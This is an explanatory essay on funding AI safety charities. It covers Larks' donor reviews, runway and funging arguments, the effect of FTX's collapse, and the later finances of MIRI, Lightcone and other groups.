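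Other organisations indicated that they had little need for donations. Redwood Research, a new group in Berkeley that tests safety ideas on working AI systems, had recently suggested that more funding would not let it produce much more. That is more useful to a donor than a runway estimate because it directly addresses room for more funding. The Alignment Research Center, another new Berkeley group, was not looking for donations, and neither was the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had split off from FHI that year with $3.5 million and expected the money to last two to three years.

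Support from large funders was uneven. Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent $68.5 million on AI over the past year, but $59 million of it went to CSET and CHAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, spread about $19.4 million across AI and other causes. It gave $1.9 million to LessWrong and Lightcone, as much as Lightcone held that December. The runway formula counts only money that funders have already given or promised, so a group with a one-year runway is in less danger than that figure suggests if its main backer may give again.

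Larks came closest to quantifying funging in his discussion of BERI. Donors could restrict a gift to one of the university groups that BERI helped, such as CHAI, CSER and FHI, but he guessed that for small donors funging "might be ~100%". If so, a gift earmarked for BERI's work with CHAI would add nothing to that work, though BERI as a whole would still have more money. Larks had seen the same problem with earmarking at the Global Priorities Project in 2016. His guess therefore counted against earmarking a gift but not against giving to BERI, as his own choice confirms.

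### One donation, to the LTFF

In 2021 Larks decided to give to the LTFF, a choice he encoded in rot13, and BERI would probably have been his second choice. He explained that many of the organisations doing the best research were companies or were already well funded for their current plans, and that others disclosed too little for him to evaluate them.

Larks counted long runways against organisations. He had donated to CHAI in each of the three previous years, when it had about two years of runway, but gave it nothing once it had six. He did not favour organisations for having short runways. AI Impacts, AI Safety Support and Lightcone all had a year or less, and none was among his top two choices. BERI had slightly more than a year.

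For the LTFF itself Larks published no runway. He relied on other evidence:

- The fund had shown him applications from its May round that it had narrowly rejected, and he found some decent projects among them that he would have been happy to fund. This bears directly on what a marginal donation would do.
- He calculated that it had granted about $4.96 million in 2021, and that 85% of the money went to grants he would have made himself.
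- He asked organisations which other group they would most like to see funded, and the LTFF won by a wide margin. Some of them may have hoped for grants from it, but Larks thought that any one organisation could expect only a small share of extra donations.

In 2021 the fund received $2.1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than any other recipient and equal to about 42% of what it granted that year. Larks did not discuss whether small donations might lead the Survival and Flourishing Fund to give less.

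He also had a serious complaint about the LTFF, whose website was about eight months, 55 grants and $3.5 million out of date. Donors had no way to learn of its two latest grant rounds without asking. He donated anyway because what the fund had told him privately was adequate, but his readers could not check it.

Larks wanted the LTFF to be "sufficiently over-funded" that skilled researchers could make a career out of its grants. This seems at odds with his suspicion of large reserves. Seth Baum of GCRI had argued two years earlier that short runways deter experienced people, and Larks was now making much the same argument about individual researchers.

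One commenter would have liked Larks to make a second recommendation, chosen from the research organisations themselves, in case the LTFF, BERI and similar intermediaries were not an option. The commenter thought this would be useful to larger funders and to the LTFF.

### Conflicts of interest

Larks had criticised Open Philanthropy in 2016 for its ties to the people it evaluated. In 2021 he wrote that he had acquired many conflicts of interest and that another ethical constraint prevented him from disclosing them individually. He said readers should assume that he might have a conflict regarding any organisation in the review. He repeated the warning beside his donation decision and asked readers not to treat the decision as a recommendation.

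A commenter objected that a blanket warning about conflicts of interest doesn't inform readers about any particular group, and proposed one label for mild conflicts and another for moderate or strong ones. Larks agreed that this would be much more useful and said he had done essentially that in an earlier draft, but he found it difficult to reveal even that a conflict existed with a particular group.

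This problem affects the runway figures least, since anyone can repeat the division and the organisations supplied most of the inputs. Larks' judgements of research and of grantmakers are harder to check. He declined to evaluate Open Philanthropy's grants in 2019 because of a conflict of interest, but in 2021 he discussed them and called its grant evaluation team "extremely capable".

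## The end of the reviews in 2022 and what donors use now

On 30 August 2022 Larks announced that he did not intend to write a review that year. He gave four reasons in *Larks's Quick takes* (2022): the work took a lot of time and he was busy, he had many conflicts of interest, large donors were funding AI safety much better than when he started, and he no longer needed the reviews to stay involved in the community, which was partly why he had written them. He posted the note in case somebody else wanted to take over.

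His point about large donors came with an argument. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, was then giving money to AI safety groups through a charitable arm called the FTX Future Fund. Larks thought a small donor's options depended on what Open Philanthropy, FTX and similar funders had already done:

- If they support a large organisation, funging is almost total, and the donor "can probably just support any" of the organisations in that position.
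- If they have rejected a large organisation, a small donor who disagrees with them has a high chance of being wrong.
- If they have not heard of a small organisation, Larks probably could not help the donor either.

This argument counts more against comparing charities than against giving to them. If a gift frees up a large funder's money, that money still pays for something else, but the donor has no reason to spend weeks choosing between charities.

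Nuño Sempere, one of those who replied, suggested that Larks hire a research assistant. He thought the reviews could now do good mainly by changing the minds of Open Philanthropy and FTX. Ozzie Gooen thought their total benefit might be higher than ever, because the field was making more decisions, but that Larks' time had probably become more valuable too. The sums involved support the view that the benefit could be large. Larks had estimated Open Philanthropy's AI spending at $68.5 million in 2021, so a review that improved the use of 1% of it would have affected $685,000. But a large funder can ask a charity for its accounts, so it would have gained more from Larks' reading of the research than from his runway figures.

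### When a large funder fills the gap

Funging is close to 100% when a large donor aims for a certain total and decides last. Something like this seems to have happened after MIRI's December 2025 appeal. MIRI reports that the anonymous donor of $2.9 million offered the money "to complete our fundraiser goal". The sum was close to the shortfall MIRI then counted. If the donor chose the sum to fill that gap, an extra $100,000 from small donors in December would have left MIRI with no more money overall.

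The same appeal also offered a match, which should have the opposite effect. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match other gifts dollar for dollar, up to $1.6 million. Others gave $1,802,437, about $202,000 more than the match required, so MIRI would still have received the full $1.6 million if any one gift smaller than $202,000 had not been made. Donors could not have known this on 31 December, when $582,427 came in. Even MIRI's count in January was only just over $1.6 million.

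A large funder cannot always fill the gap. Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning each year, spoke to someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group with a political action committee. That person thought the best opportunities there depended on small donors because the law caps each person's gift (*Where I Am Donating in 2025*, 2025). *Stop donating to AI safety research* urges donors to accept the loss of a tax deduction and move their giving from research charities to lobbying groups, which it describes as severely underfunded by comparison.

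### When a refusal is good evidence

How much a small donor should learn from a large funder's refusal depends on the reason for it. Suppose that half of all large organisations deserve a donation, and that a large funder supports 80% of the deserving ones and 20% of the others. If it rejects an organisation, the chance that the organisation deserves a donation falls from 50% to 20%. Now suppose the funder first rules out half of all organisations for reasons unrelated to merit, such as bad publicity. A refusal then lowers the chance only to 40%. If the donor knows that bad publicity was the only reason for the refusal, the chance stays at 50%.

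Lightcone Infrastructure says its own case is of the last kind. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, an appeal from late 2024, Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, wrote that Good Ventures would no longer accept Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone. He attributed this to concern for the reputation of Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Good Ventures gives away, and believed most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. Lightcone had an obvious interest in this explanation, but a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy later wrote that LessWrong had been strongly positive for the AI safety team's goals, which supports Habryka's account.

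The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave Lightcone less than it might have. About half of the people who recommend the fund's grants usually had to recuse themselves when Lightcone applied, because they were friends with Lightcone's staff.

In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), Dickens went beyond doubting Open Philanthropy's refusals. He made it a rule of thumb not to fund anything it had funded, because he was 80% confident that it had bad judgement on AI policy. A commenter objected that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". A funder with poor judgement will still pick some good charities, so its approval is not enough to rule one out. Dickens has a better case for ignoring its refusals, because he wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until somebody proves it safe, and a funder with other aims may reject a group for pursuing such a ban.

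### Groups that large funders miss

Larks' last case describes a reviewer's limits, which a donor may not have. A large funder can easily overlook a new group that needs less than $250,000, or a researcher who needs money quickly. A donor who knows the people involved may be better informed than either the funder or Larks.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, advises donors in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* to use this kind of local knowledge. He warns that other funders have probably already funded the best of the well-known opportunities, so those that remain are disproportionately ones they passed over. If they passed over a project only because they had never heard of it, he considers funding it "a great trade".

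Runway is also most informative here, because these groups have no wealthy backer to top up their savings.

Larks left out small groups that large funders know about but do not support. PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, may be one of them. Dickens planned to give it $40,000 in 2025, partly because it was small and no grantmaker supported it.

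### The collapse of FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022, less than three months after Larks' note. Larks had counted FTX among the funders whose support made a small donor's choice unimportant. His argument was reasonable in August, but it assumed the large funders would still be there when a charity needed its next grant.

Charities lost future FTX grants, and FTX's bankruptcy estate could also demand back money they had already received. Lightcone returned about half of what it had received from the FTX Future Fund and spent another 15% on legal fees, leaving it with about 35%. Tallinn and an associated fund provided $1.7 million for the settlement. In return, Tallinn expected to withhold half of each future grant recommended for Lightcone until the withheld money totaled $1.29 million.

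This made a small gift worth more, even where funging was total. Suppose small donors had given Lightcone $100,000 in early 2022 and FTX had given $100,000 less as a result. Lightcone would have seemed no better off at the time, but it would have avoided about $65,000 in repayments and legal costs, if these had fallen in proportion to FTX's funding.

Larks' formula could not have shown the danger either, because it counts a promised grant as cash, whoever promised it, and assumes the charity will keep all the money it has received. His last estimates predate Lightcone's FTX money, so they do not contain this error.

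### MIRI and Lightcone after the 2021 estimates

The later appeals of MIRI and Lightcone contain enough figures to repeat Larks' division.

| Organisation and date | Money held | Next year's budget | Runway in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, December 2021 | $30m | $6m | 5.2 (Larks' figure) |
| MIRI, December 2024 | $16m | $6.5m to $7m | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | $10m | $8m | 1.25 |
| Lightcone, December 2021 | $1.9m | $2m | 1.0 (Larks' figure) |
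| Lightcone, late 2024 | $200,000 | $3m | 0.07 |

The 2021 estimate was useful in MIRI's case. It implied that MIRI would not need donations for several years, and MIRI held no fundraiser until December 2025. MIRI had planned one a year earlier but dropped the idea because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well (MIRI 2024). A donor who gave elsewhere in 2021 because of MIRI's long runway therefore lost little by waiting to give to MIRI.

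The estimate could not show what MIRI would raise money for. MIRI had begun to scale back its technical research in late 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 it started to move towards warning the public and policymakers about AI. MIRI said it did not know how many of its past donors would support the new work. In the 2025 appeal, 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money from individuals, and 195 new donors gave the rest. With the large gifts that followed, MIRI roughly tripled its reserves.

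About 71% of the individual donations arrived on or after 25 December. MIRI still had enough money for more than a year, so it could wait for them. A charity with only a month of funding left would have had to plan its closure before it knew whether its appeal had succeeded.

Lightcone's history is harder to reconcile with its estimate. It outgrew its planned budget and came to spend about $8 million a year, a rate at which the $1.9 million would have lasted less than three months. Its funders paid for the growth. FTX encouraged it to expand aggressively, and Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records $4.5 million over two years. Lightcone also borrowed about $16.5 million from Tallinn, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, to buy a hotel in Berkeley, which it turned into a conference venue.

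Lightcone closed its earlier Berkeley offices in March 2023, but Habryka said this was because he had lost trust in the wider community they served. Open Philanthropy had already begun to withdraw its support. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.96 million in funding, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects and $370,000 as an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work.

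Habryka estimated very roughly that funders who had provided two thirds of Lightcone's money in 2022 had since dropped out, and that another sixth would go towards the FTX settlement, leaving one sixth. Individual donors filled part of the gap, including Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who gave $1 million each in 2023. By late 2024 Lightcone had $200,000 in the bank, which would last less than four weeks at its expected spending of $3 million over the next 12 months.

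Lightcone's one-year runway in the 2021 review was a fair sign that it depended on its funders giving again. It did not show which funders would leave, or that Lightcone would quadruple its planned spending before they did. AI Safety Support and AI Impacts had shorter runways in the same review, so a donor looking for the group most at risk would have started with them.

Lightcone's earned income also complicates the formula. The charity expected its venue to cost $2.6 million in 2025, including interest, and to bring in the same amount from clients. A donor who divides savings by total spending will estimate a much shorter runway than one who first subtracts this income from spending. The income is uncertain, but in 2024 it was $1.8 million, compared with the $1 million expected.

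Lightcone Infrastructure needed about $2 million in donations for 2026 and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. The donation page for *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155. Lightcone may also have received money by other routes, but a total so close to the minimum suggests that small donors can still matter to an organisation that large funders once supported.

### Larks' doubts and the reviews' successors

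Larks later described the reviews as a huge amount of somewhat painful work. He had never been sure how many people they helped. They received many upvotes, but so did posts that took far less effort, and he had few other ways to measure their effect. Some donors told him, sometimes years later, that they had benefited, but they generally did not say by how much. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, but Larks knew of nothing Suleyman did as a result.

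Austin Chen, the founder of the donation platform Manifund, was open to paying Larks for the past reviews or commissioning new ones for 2022 and 2023. A list of Larks' posts through January 2025 includes no further review. One reader of *Larks's Shortform*, the LessWrong copy of the 2022 note, had informally committed to taking over the reviews. Another reader had never cared about where to donate but would miss the reviews, which they used to catch up on research and to give beginners a dozen papers to start with.

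Later surveys of the field met this need better than they met the donor's. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* lists Larks' reviews among its predecessors and gives the approximate size of research teams. The 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* is organised by line of research and lists people, staff numbers, recent outputs, critics and funders for each. Its entry on experiments with current AI models, including deliberate demonstrations of misaligned behaviour, has a question mark for the number of staff and "Various" for the funders, so a donor could not use it to estimate anyone's runway.

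The reviews may have no direct successor partly because a few large funders supply most of the money and employ their own evaluators. People capable of running an independent evaluator can usually join one of these funders or work in the field directly. The field is also small and many people in it are friends, so they may be reluctant to criticise each other in public.

Some donors still want the kind of information Larks used to collect. For example, a reader commenting on the 2025 appeal from MIRI asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years.

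### How charities and donors use runway now

Charities used runway before Larks did and have continued to use it since his reviews ended. MIRI (2017) set its fundraising targets by estimating how fast it could grow while keeping a runway of a year and a half. Its later target was two years.

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an appeal by a research group that studies risks such as AI-enabled coups, gives runway as end dates rather than a number of years. Forethought had enough money for its baseline budget until mid-December 2026, and it asked for $3.9 million to fund an expanded budget until June 2027. The appeal thus separates the funding of current work from the cost of growth, whereas Larks gave a single figure. But each charity chooses its own target and budget, and no reviewer compares the figures across charities.

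Mowshowitz's guide is the closest of these to a cross-charity comparison. He sorts organisations by his confidence in them and by how much more money they could use: less than about $250,000, up to about $2 million, or more. These bands measure room for more funding directly. He can also rate a group highly while telling donors to hold off, as he did with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he listed as needing no money for now. He admits he had no time to investigate every group seriously, and he discloses ties to Lightcone, his first choice.

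Zvi also objects to giving only where the next dollar seems most urgent. If donors wait until a charity's main work is in danger, they penalise charities that live within their means and reward those that put their best projects at risk. He tells donors who insist on being the "funder of last resort" to stop. Larks had made a similar criticism of his own rule when he raised his limit from 12 months to 18.

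Coefficient Giving has itself become concerned about the field's dependence on it. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published while it was still called Open Philanthropy, argued that a wider range of funders would make the field more resilient. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and would give $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's share of the money listed would fall from nearly three quarters to a little over half, because other funders expected to grow even faster. The figures are often best guesses, and some of the money appears twice.

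The bulletin puts the LTFF, Larks' last choice, at only about $3 million and warns that a transition may delay its grants. It also lists a new fund, Lightcone Commons, which planned to give away $20 million in 2026. The fund's first backers include the LTFF, Tallinn and Moskovitz, so Moskovitz was helping pay for grants run by an organisation that Good Ventures would not fund.

Many donors expect employees of AI companies to give still more money as they become able to sell their shares. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that this is a reason to give early, because some political opportunities will have closed by 2028, possibly before the new money arrives. On that view, a donor in 2026 should ask how soon a charity can use a gift, and should treat a long runway as a reason not to give only if the gift would sit unspent.
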